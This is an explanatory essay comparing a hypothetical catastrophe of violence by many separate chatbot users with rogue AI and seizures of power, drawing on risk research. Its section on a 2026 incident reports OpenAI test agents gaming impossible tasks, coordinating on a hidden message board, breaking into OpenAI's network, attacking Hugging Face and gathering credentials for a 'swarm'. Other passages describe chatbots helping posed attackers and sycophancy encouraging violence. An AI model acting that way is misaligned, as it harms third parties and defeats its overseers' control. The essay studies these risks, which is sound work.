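# Mass violence by many separate users of one AI application, and how it differs from rogue AI

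## What the scenario is

Many-user violence is a hypothetical catastrophe in which a large number of people, acting separately, each kill one person or a few with help from the same AI application. Each killing would be an ordinary murder on its own, and only the total number of deaths makes them a catastrophe. Nobody takes over a government, and the application has no aims that the deaths would serve. Most writing about AI catastrophe is instead about either rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals nobody gave it and escapes the control of its developer and users, or a small group that gets hold of a weapon of mass destruction.

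As of October 2026, no event of this kind has occurred. Individual attackers have used chatbots before killing people, but a handful of such cases is still very far from the scenario. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group whose summary appears in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the attack.

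No published work deals with exactly this pattern. The scenario combines ideas from several areas of research, and the links between them are inferred. The idea that AI gives more people harmful abilities comes from research on malicious use, and the idea that a conversation might strengthen a wish to kill comes from research on flattery and companionship in chatbots. The contrast with rogue AI comes from work on loss of control.

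Researchers use the term "threat model" for a detailed account of how AI might lead to disaster. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a related one, in which AI causes several different harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth, that make each other worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales argues that this is plausible enough to take seriously, not that it is inevitable. In many-user violence, smaller harms also add up to a catastrophe, but they are all of one kind and need not interact.

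*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the US standards agency, divides a threat profile into four parts: the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, the way they would use the model, and the mechanism by which harm follows. The mechanism is unusual in many-user violence because each success does a little damage and the total grows only with the number of people who succeed, whereas a single success with a biological weapon can do enormous damage.

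Many unconnected AI users already cause a lesser harm, each to a few victims, by making sexual images of real people without their consent. NIST counts this among the current misuses of AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that such misuse is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. Scattered harms are hard to count, and there is no obvious reason why AI help with scattered killings would be easier to count.

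### The basic terms

A chatbot is built on a model, a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text or other output. A company turns the model into an application by adding other software. Bengio and colleagues give content filters and a user interface as examples. Two applications can therefore use the same model but behave differently. Besides conversing, an AI agent uses tools, takes actions on the Web or on a computer, and pursues a goal with little or no human oversight.

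The provider is the company that runs the application and can see, refuse or cut off its use. It may not be the company that trained the model. NIST distinguishes a model's initial developer from the firms that adapt it and build products on it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone can then run and alter the model privately, so there may be no provider.

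Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and others who already hold power. Many-user violence is bottom-up. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, questions the usual division between misuse and misalignment (an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions), partly because much of the technical work against one also helps against the other.

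Uplift is the harm a person can do with the tool beyond what the next best source of help would allow. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, which compare people who attempt a task with an AI model against people who have, for instance, only the internet. This measure does not fit many-user violence well. Killing one person takes far less expertise than building a weapon of mass destruction, so an application may add little to a killer's abilities, but it might increase the number of killers. NIST mentions that models can increase the number of people who take part in malicious activity, but a study that assigns volunteers a task cannot show whether an application would have made anyone want to attempt it.

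### Four conditions

The scenario requires all of the following.

1. **Many people decide to kill.** Behind every death stands a person who meant to cause it.
2. **Each decision is separate.** The killers have no common leader or plan, and they do not contact each other.
3. **Each act is small.** It causes one death or a few.
4. **One application helps them all.** The help has to make a difference, either to what the person can do or to whether the person does it.

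Users can be separate without being statistically independent, because two people who never meet can still react to the same change in an application they both use. For example, an update might make a chatbot more agreeable for everyone on the same day. The possibility of such a common cause is a large part of why the definition includes the shared application.

The scenario requires that the AI's help made a difference, because an attacker's use of an AI application doesn't by itself show that it contributed to the violence. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Among that many people, some will commit murder whatever the software does, and some of those murderers will have talked to a chatbot beforehand, just as they will have used a phone.

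Numbers on this scale also show how small acts could reach a catastrophic sum. The total is the number of users, multiplied by the share of them who kill because of the application's help, multiplied by the deaths per killer:

total deaths = users × share who kill × deaths per killer

If one in 100,000 of 700 million users killed one person each, 7,000 people would die. If one in 10,000 killed two people each, 140,000 would die. Both shares are invented, and the 700 million figure combines the users of several systems. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that nearly all the uncertainty is in the share of users who would kill, since the number of users is roughly known and the deaths per killer are low by definition.

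### What the application does

An application could help a killer as an adviser, an agent or an encourager, or as all three for the same person. These terms describe the effect of its output and do not imply that the software wants anything.

An adviser supplies information and helps with planning, while the person does the rest. Existing products already fill this role. CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested ten leading chatbots by posing as would-be attackers, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. These results show that the help is available, but not that it gives attackers uplift, because a search engine might have served them just as well.

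An agent carries out steps itself after a person has decided what should happen. Agents that browse, handle files and delegate work to other agents are already on the market. The case of an ordinary customer using one to do part of the work of a killing is hypothetical. An agent that committed the physical act is even further off, because it would need a machine to act through.

Delegation might also make people more willing to commit violence. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that automation lets attackers stay anonymous and psychologically distant from their victims, so some people may attempt attacks they would otherwise have avoided. They point to military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and frequently develop post-traumatic stress. If even that much contact is hard to bear, removing it could make people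 much more willing to attack. This evidence is suggestive at best, because drone operators, unlike civilians with a grudge, act under orders.

An encourager strengthens a user's wish to kill. This role is conceivable because existing AI systems tend toward sycophancy, which means flattering or validating users even when that involves giving them false or harmful information. Some systems, called AI companions, also simulate a personal relationship. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that the companion application Character.AI advised beating someone up in one test, but that such replies are not typical of other chatbots. AI systems do therefore occasionally encourage violence, but the idea that this could turn large numbers of people into killers is hypothetical and probably has the least evidence of any part of the scenario.

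Part of the worry is that nobody else hears the conversation. Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026) quotes CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, telling a conference, "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one." People who might object to a violent broadcast can at least see it. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that people would come to trust chatbots and that whoever controls the system could exploit that trust, though they had disinformation in mind. In many-user violence, nobody has to exploit the trust deliberately, because a chatbot that agrees too readily could have the same effect.

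A chatbot's encouragement of violence is awkward to classify. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. A chatbot that talks a user into violence has malfunctioned, at least from the developer's point of view, and a user who then kills with its help has also misused it.

### An imagined case and its neighbours

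Suppose a chatbot has several hundred million users, and a new version endorses whatever they bring to it slightly more readily than the old one did. Over the next year, several thousand users in many countries, all strangers to each other, each kill one or two people. Each had talked with the chatbot for weeks. It agreed with some that their grievance was unbearable, helped others plan, and made some of the arrangements for a few. Police treat the murders as separate cases, which in most respects they are. Somebody later compares the files and notices that the killers all used the same application.

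The scenario differs from one in which a single person controls a great many weapons, such as the case Brundage and colleagues describe of a lone attacker who launches many armed drones at once. The death toll might be the same, but only one person would have decided to kill. Arresting that person beforehand would prevent all the deaths, whereas an arrest prevents one or two when there are thousands of separate killers.

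If the thousands of killers belong to an organised militia, their decisions are no longer separate. They may use the chatbot just as unconnected users would, but they also have leaders, a plan and messages to each other, which investigators can follow from one member to the next. The line between separate and joint decisions is blurred. Someone who imitates a murder from the news has still decided alone, but people who urge each other on in an online forum probably have not.

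A single person who releases a pathogen falls outside the scenario for a different reason. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an extremist group uses a leaked AI model to make a virus that kills millions. Once released, the virus spreads without anyone making another decision, whereas in many-user violence each additional killer has to decide to kill. A safeguard that stops half of those killers therefore saves roughly half of the victims. Stopping half of the people who would release a pathogen may save nobody, because Hendrycks and colleagues note that in such situations "it only takes one individual".

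If the killers got help from unrelated sources, or had no help, the result would be a crime wave. It could be just as deadly, but no company could do anything about it by changing its product.

The remaining related scenario is an AI system that kills without any human deciding to kill. It is rogue AI if it pursues a goal nobody gave it and is no longer under its developer's control. A person can also start such a system on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss ChaosGPT as an example of a rogue AI that people create intentionally. This 2023 open-source project turned GPT-4 into an agent and instructed it to "destroy humanity", but it only did some research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. Because a person chose its goal, ChaosGPT counts here as misuse in the sense given above, by one user rather than many.

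In a harder case between the two, an AI system with a goal of its own might pursue it by talking thousands of users, one at a time, into murder. The four conditions would hold, because many people would decide to kill, each separately and on a small scale, and one application would have helped them all. The case is excluded by the stipulation at the start that the application has no aims the deaths would serve, though the police files would not show this difference.

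## How it differs from rogue AI and from a seizure of control

The best-known scenarios of AI catastrophe each have a single source. One is rogue AI, and another is a small group using AI to seize power. For example, a government might use automated surveillance and weapons to stay in power permanently, or the head of an AI company might turn its most advanced model against everyone else.

The table compares these two threats with many-user violence, each in its pure form. The entries are inferences from work on the separate threats.

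| | Many-user violence | Rogue AI | Seizure of power by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who intends the harm** | Each killer intends a death or a few; nobody intends the total | Possibly no human | The group, which intends to gain control and may accept deaths |
| **Decisions needed** | Thousands, by different people | One system's escape may be enough | Those of a few people, plus anyone whose help they still need |
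| **Coordination** | None | Close, if copies of the system communicate | Close, under a leader |
| **Response to opposition** | Individuals adapt, but the crowd does not learn as a whole | The system may work around defences | The group works around defences and may turn the state against opponents |
| **Limit on the total** | The number of people willing to kill | Possibly none | The group's aims and the strength of its opponents |
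| **What ends it** | Arrests, changes to the application or its withdrawal | Shutting down every copy | Defeat, revolt or collapse from within |
| **Recovery** | Likely, because institutions survive | Perhaps impossible | Slow, or impossible if control becomes permanent |

### Intent and the number of decisions

A group that seizes power intends the overall outcome, and any deaths are incidental, since a coup can succeed without killing anyone. In many-user violence, the users intend the deaths but not the overall outcome. Rogue AI may involve no wish to harm anyone. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to prevent them from switching it off or to turn their bodies into paperclips. Staying switched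 on and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so even a harmless-looking goal could lead to mass death.

Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could let an ever smaller group control a whole population without millions of willing functionaries. If so, AI would make it easier to seize power with few people's cooperation, whereas it can only add to many-user violence by increasing the number of people who kill.

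Because one success may be enough, rogue AI resembles the release of a pathogen, and an imperfect safeguard is worth less against it than against many separate killers. Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of attempts. Against 10,000 would-be killers with one victim each, it prevents 9,500 deaths and leaves 500. Now suppose that AI systems make 20 independent attempts to escape for good, and that any one success would be a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

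1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

These numbers are invented, and attempts by copies of one model would hardly be independent.

### Opposition, limits and recovery

A rogue AI might hide, copy itself or sabotage the people trying to shut it down, and a group of plotters can resist in similar ways. Many-user violence falls between these and a passive hazard such as a polluted river, which does nothing to stop a clean-up. A user refused by the chatbot may look for help elsewhere, but what one killer learns does not reach the others unless it appears in the news or on a forum. Defenders face thousands of separate opponents, most of them beginners, rather than one that keeps improving. That probably makes each killer easier to stop, but there is no headquarters to raid and no leader who could call off the violence.

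A lone attacker can direct only as many AI systems as one person has the attention to manage. Violence by many users is limited instead by the number of people willing to kill, because each killer directs their own systems.

Kasirzadeh describes a misaligned superintelligence as having no natural limit like the shortage of prey that limits predators, because acquiring computing power makes it better at acquiring more. She assumes that such a system can exist and can reach critical parts of the world economy, such as factories and energy grids.

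The most important difference is probably whether society can recover. Bales uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers both extinction and permanent dictatorship. Many-user violence does not come close to this by itself. Even the 140,000 deaths in the invented example above would leave governments, hospitals and courts working. A seizure of power, however, might be permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that past regimes often fell at vulnerable moments, such as the death of a dictator, and that AI could keep a regime in power through them.

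A government's response to many-user violence might do more lasting damage than the killings. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments trying to prevent misuse by ordinary people might resort to intense surveillance and reserve AI for a trusted minority, which could end in an entrenched totalitarian regime. The misuses they discuss are bioterrorism, uncontrolled AI agents and disinformation, but thousands of murders by users of one chatbot would give a government much the same excuse.

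### The attack on Hugging Face

Many-user violence lacks the kind of coordination seen in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts the attack among "dangerous actions that no human directed".

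Nobody had told the agents to harm Hugging Face, and harm does not seem to have been their aim. Many had received test tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to make the scoring software pass them anyway. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In many-user violence, by contrast, the killers all mean to do harm, and none of them is part of a joint effort.

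The agents worked together closely, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board during the periods when it was active. Investigators picked 30 agent runs at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. As a group, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A thousand unconnected killers get no such help from each other, so each can do only what a lone killer could.

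The agents also recovered from setbacks. In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the system the agents were using to communicate, which wiped an earlier message board. The leaders of that response did not know the board existed, and within days agents had set up another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents then spent almost a week breaking into OpenAI's network, until an alert on 19 July led the company to start shutting down the test runs. It later quarantined the model that had done most of the damage.

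The incident only partly fits the definition of rogue AI. The agents escaped control, but most were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, using methods it had not allowed. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for what they called a "swarm" in their messages, which is closer to pursuing a goal nobody gave them.

The agents resemble the users in many-user violence in one respect, which is that their behavior had a common cause before they had any contact. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Agents built on the same few models got stuck on hopeless tasks, started looking for ways to cheat, and only then noticed each other. A change to a chatbot could also push many people in the same direction, but people who never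 notice each other cannot build on each other's work.

The figures are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, did not receive every message, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI's own account also describes the coordination, so there is little doubt that it happened.

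### Is misuse one threat, two, or none?

Some AI safety researchers divide misuse into two threats with little in common. One is that people who are currently weak gain offence-dominant capabilities, which help attackers more than defenders. The usual example is a terrorist group that lacks the skill to make a biological weapon and gets it from an AI. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is about this danger. The other threat is concentration of power, in which AI gives people who are already powerful an advantage that nobody can challenge.

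Misuse by many separate users is treated separately from a seizure of control because the remedies differ. A company can deal with weak attackers by training its models to refuse dangerous requests, or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Neither measure does much to stop the head of that company, or a government that takes over the model. Better computer security stops thieves, but these people may be authorized to use the model. The proposed remedies for a seizure of control are controls on insiders and openness about what AI companies are doing, which makes a small conspiracy harder to hide. If people call both threats "misuse", a company that works on refusals can appear to be dealing with misuse in general while the worse danger remains.

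One objection is that refusals can also hinder powerful people. If the ordinary version of a model reliably refuses to help with a coup, a company head who wants that help needs a version without refusals, and other staff may be able to control access to it. This objection seems right for flagrant crimes but is less convincing for things powerful people routinely do, such as watching dissidents, which a model might not recognise as wrong.

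Many-user violence clearly belongs with the threats from weak people, but it is not typical of them, because the application might increase the number of killers more than their abilities. Refusals are therefore only part of the remedy. They can block advice and practical help, but a chatbot may encourage violence by agreeing with a long series of complaints, none of which is a request it could refuse.

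In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He reasons that misusing an AI agent will increasingly mean telling it to do something by itself, and that from then on the process looks much the same as if the AI had chosen the harmful course on its own. He thinks technical work such as monitoring would help against both, because monitoring users takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring models. Checking whether a model might suddenly turn against its developers is also like checking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted in it.

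Ngo thinks the actor's identity matters more on the political side. He notes that states have probably built the worst biological weapons, though most people discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists. Someone worried about terrorists might want to restrict open-weight models, while someone worried about states might want more of them, because they help defenders and states will have AI anyway. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. These coalitions range from small terrorist groups to very large ones, and outsiders can often oppose them without knowing whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

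The killers in many-user violence are not a misaligned coalition, because they do not form a group or seek power. Even if one killer and a chatbot count as a tiny coalition, its aim is to kill someone. Ngo's range from small to large does not help classify many-user violence, because the large total is made up of many very small, separate cases.

His point about shared technical work is stronger, because a provider that monitors conversations for signs of planned violence could use much of the same system to detect a model that encourages it. But the source of the intention still matters. A user who brought the intention has to be stopped, but if the chatbot created it, stopping one user leaves the cause in place for all the others.

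### Harms that add up and harms that interact

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause. They attribute malicious use to intent, AI races to the competitive environment of companies and states, organisational risks to accidents, and rogue AIs to problems internal to the technology. Each killing in many-user violence falls under malicious use, but the reason there are thousands of them may fall under another category. If a company rushed out a flawed update because a rival was about to release one, competition would be part of the cause. If its staff had overlooked a warning, organisational failure would be too.

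Kasirzadeh sorts existential risks by how they unfold. Under her "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence causes abrupt, large-scale events. Ord takes this view of catastrophe and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents after years of manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment. Societies that might once have coped then fall apart.

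Many-user violence does not match either hypothesis. It has no decisive moment, and it lacks the interaction on which the accumulative hypothesis depends. Murders add up, but one murder does not make the next more damaging, whereas unemployment might make a population more open to propaganda. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, uses the same two terms and lists five accumulative risks, which include mass unemployment and the concentration of power but not violence by many individuals.

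Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can become a global one, as COVID-19 showed. That reply does not apply well to many-user violence, because murder does not spread along supply chains as a shortage does. Fear might spread, but it would have to do a great deal of damage to cause an irreversible collapse.

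Her policy advice is more useful here. She recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks, and for accumulative risks a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. Many-user violence seems to need some of both. One company can change the application for everybody at once, but the records of the violence's effects are scattered across the files of many police forces. The company's control is of little use if nobody puts those files together, and a police force that did so could not repair the application itself.

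The polycrisis model requires several kinds of harm, and Bales treats the question of what counts as one kind as partly practical. Nobody would count disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday as two kinds of harm. By the same reasoning, thousands of killings by users of one chatbot are a single kind of harm and would not make a polycrisis by themselves.

Many-user violence could still contribute to an existential catastrophe. Bales distinguishes misuse from systemic harm, which emerges from the actions of many agents rather than a single act. Many-user violence has features of both. He argues that disruptive attacks by small groups could use up resources that society needs for other problems, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals, and that repeated disasters wear people down. Thousands of additional murders would put similar pressure on police and courts. In his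 model, a society with less capacity to respond is also less able to prevent an extreme concentration of power or a takeover by AI. This is the most plausible way for many-user violence to contribute to an existential catastrophe, but it also depends on several other things going wrong.

### Mixed cases

If a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and people with a grievance give high ratings to replies that agree with them, the training could strengthen a tendency to endorse violence even though nobody at the company intended it. OpenAI describes something comparable in the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Elaborate forms of cheating became more common in a training run that contributed to the model, and the training then reinforced them.

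An application with such a flaw could cause violence by many users without being a rogue AI. It has no goal that the deaths would serve, and it does not resist repair. The repair might still fail if the company filters out the worst replies but leaves the underlying tendency in place.

An AI that deliberately recruited killers would be a rogue AI, but it might be possible to tell it from a flawed chatbot only when somebody intervened. If a provider blocked the most dangerous users, a flawed chatbot would have fewer people to influence, while a recruiting AI might look for replacements, change its arguments or move to another application. The recruiting AI's victims might also have something in common, whereas unconnected killers would mostly choose victims because of private grudges.

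No AI system is known to have recruited people in this way. In the Hugging Face incident, agents passed goals to other agents. OpenAI reports that one agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and that another told it to go ahead, giving it a six-minute deadline. Results from software agents are weak evidence of how readily people would take up such a goal from a chatbot.

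Humans could also do the recruiting. A leader who controlled a popular chatbot might adjust it to stir up users against political opponents, then deny any part in the violence. This would be a seizure of power through scattered killings. Ngo's term fits the leader and the chatbot well enough, but most of the killers would not know they were helping anyone take power.

### Would perfect obedience help?

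A model that always did exactly what its user asked, and nothing the user had ruled out, would probably make many-user violence worse. It would never refuse a request, so it would give advice, practical help and encouragement to anyone who asked for them. But it would not push an unwilling user towards violence, which would remove one possible cause of the killings. The overall effect depends on how many killers need help and how many need persuading, which nobody knows.

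An AI system that obeyed people about both its goals and its methods would, almost by definition, not go rogue. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly pursuing a goal that people had given them, but one agent noted in its written reasoning that its instructions were to break into the test target, not Hugging Face. A user could also order an obedient system to keep acting indefinitely without further orders, but the danger would then come from the instruction.

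A group trying to seize power would gain the most from obedient machines, which would replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AGI gave whoever controlled it a decisive advantage, a malevolent group could use it to dominate the world even if the system did exactly what the group intended. Making AI obey its operators therefore does not protect against operators who would misuse it.

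If a model puts its provider's rules above its users' wishes, the provider can have it refuse to help any user kill, which makes violence by many users less likely. But the model would still obey whoever controls the provider. A model that refused to help anyone with murder or a coup, including its owners, would protect better against both mass violence by users and a seizure of control. However, its owners could not fully control it, and they would find it harder to correct a flaw in its judgement.

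## Arguments about destructive power in many hands

Long before chatbots, people worried that inventions would let individuals do damage that once took an army. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this worry into a general theory of dangerous technology, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks it is mostly luck that nobody has drawn a black one yet.

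Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from everyday materials instead. A ban on physics research would have failed sooner or later, because scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery, and governments would probably have banned the materials only after several cities had been destroyed. Even in his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance.

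The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every illegal act by an individual or small group, even an act that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
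- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That death toll, as a share of population, is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

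### Between easy nukes and global warming

Bostrom defines a type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more harm per use can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, so the technology might not qualify. A pathogen that took the same effort to make would qualify if a single release could kill billions.

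Bostrom expects devastation in his "easy nukes" scenario because hundreds of people would each destroy a city without coordinating. A single attacker would probably not be enough, because losing one city would not end civilisation and one person would struggle to attack hundreds of cities without getting caught. His argument therefore involves many separate killers, though far fewer than many-user violence requires, and each is far more destructive.

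In a type-2b vulnerability, very many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. An example is global warming several times worse than the real one. No single driver noticeably affects the climate, and there would be no problem if only a small fraction of people drove. The incentive therefore has to appeal to nearly everyone, as money and convenience do.

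Many-user violence falls between these two types. Its harms are small and add up, as in type-2b, but its motives are those of type-1, because murder does not appeal to most people, and Bostrom lists hatred, revenge and delusion among the reasons somebody might blow up a city. It lacks both the enormous damage per act that lets rare motives cause a catastrophe in type-1 and the near-universal participation that lets small harms cause one in type-2b. The total harm should therefore be small, unless something makes the motives much more common.

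Bostrom describes one type-2b scenario in which ordinary people kill in large numbers. In "runaway mob", a mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, and so keeps growing. Even a peaceful person then has a strong reason to join, whereas a chatbot user who declines to kill anyone faces no such threat.

### How many people it takes

In a world of about 8 billion people, Bostrom's threshold of 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. The number of killers needed to reach it is:

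killers needed = 1.2 billion ÷ deaths per killer

Devastating civilisation in Bostrom's sense would take 1,200 killers if each could destroy a city of a million people. If each killed two people, it would take 600 million killers, or six out of every seven of the 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. Many-user violence therefore has no realistic chance of causing such devastation, and Bostrom's hypothesis could be true without making this kind of violence any more likely.

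A weaker part of his argument still applies. He claims that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it, so somebody in a large enough population almost certainly will. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. Together they could kill everyone alive if each could kill a million others, but 16,000 people would die if each killed two.

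However, many more people are willing to commit one murder than to destroy a city. In a note on computer crime, Bostrom similarly says that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than carry out malicious hacking, because hacking is so much less destructive. He also observes that murders still happen in well-governed countries, and warns that such imperfect control could have vastly greater consequences if individuals gained much more destructive power. In many-user violence, each person's destructive power hardly changes, so the harm grows only if more people act. Estimating how many would act requires evidence about why people kill, which an argument about new weapons does not supply.

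Partial prevention would achieve much less against type-1 vulnerabilities than against many-user violence. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be, so nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause devastation. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number required happens to lie between its old size and its new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the chance is:

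0.3 ÷ 6 = 5% to 0.3 ÷ 3 = 10%

A safeguard against many-user violence that cut the death toll from 300,000 to 150,000 would save 150,000 lives, even though the toll would still be above a fixed total such as 100,000. It would therefore be strange to judge the safeguard only by the chance of passing that total. Someone who did so could get a figure just as low, because the number of killers is also very uncertain.

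Bostrom's case for near-perfect preventive policing is weaker here because it depends on scenarios in which a few failures, or even one, would be intolerable. For global warming, he accepts that a few polluters may escape control and that governments can punish others afterwards. Murder is worse than pollution, and punishment comes too late for the victim, but every society already survives some failures to prevent murder.

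### Who belongs to the residual

Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, Ćirković argues that researchers should find out what makes people join it. He warns against imagining a fixed list of dangerous people, because the group can persist while its members change, as the richest 1% does from year to year.

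Ćirković hypothesises that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. He therefore recommends resisting totalitarian movements and helping radicalised people to turn back.

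A novel is weak evidence about real attackers. Ćirković also cites scholars of totalitarianism but presents no data on who becomes willing to kill. His hypothesis also seems to fit many-user violence poorly, because grudges against a relative or colleague would probably matter more there than hatred of humanity. But his general point, that the number of willing people can change, is even more important here than in Bostrom's scenarios. In type-1, a technology gives the means to people who already have the motive, whereas a chatbot that encouraged violence would also supply some of the motive.

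Bostrom considers changing people's motives as a remedy. He doubts that anyone could make the whole population much more altruistic, partly because advertisers, religious organisations, social movements and schools already compete to influence people. The same competition might make it hard for an overly agreeable chatbot to make its users murderous. But Bostrom's remedy would have to work on a large part of humanity, whereas a chatbot could cause thousands of murders by influencing a tiny share of its users.

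Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies before anyone invents them, much as a strategy game shows players which inventions lead to which. Governments could then steer away from the black balls. He concedes that some of the biggest threats may work through society and culture, and that these could be far harder to predict than a spectacular weapon. Many-user violence would be hard to map because chatbots already exist, and the dangerous change might be a slight shift in how readily one agrees with its users.

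### Dynamite, rifles and software

Security scholars have studied the spread of destructive power with more attention to actual weapons. Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, in *The Future of Violence* (2015), argue that computer networks, robotics and biotechnology allow individuals to threaten people far away, and expose everyone to such threats. These technologies also spread the means of defence, so they do not only increase danger. Many-user violence is a crude case of what Wittes and Blum describe, because anybody could be a killer or a victim. But most of the killers would not need to attack from far away, and would probably already know where their victims live.

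Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) is the most useful work on precedents. Her theory of "lethal empowerment" holds that violent individuals and groups tend to choose technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to obtain, even when more advanced weapons exist. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and it was soon widely used in mining and construction. Within a few decades, anarchists and other militants were using it for bombings in many countries. The Kalashnikov, a Soviet army rifle from the late 1940s, spread to insurgents and criminals through foreign production and arms transfers, and then through black markets.

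The bombings declined as governments tightened controls on explosives and police forces began to cooperate across borders against anarchists. The movements behind the bombings also weakened or changed their methods, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the controls caused. Violence with Kalashnikovs has not ended in the same way, because the rifles last for decades and huge numbers remain in circulation. Peace settlements and weapons collection have reduced the violence in particular places, but the remaining rifles can still be used in later wars.

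An AI application with a provider is more like dynamite, because a supplier can turn a customer away. An open-weight model is more like the rifle, because copies still work after the developer changes its mind about releasing it. The comparison with dynamite is limited because many dynamite bombers shared a cause and learned from each other, whereas the killers in many-user violence are strangers with different reasons. Dynamite also let one person do much more damage than before, which may not be true of a chatbot.

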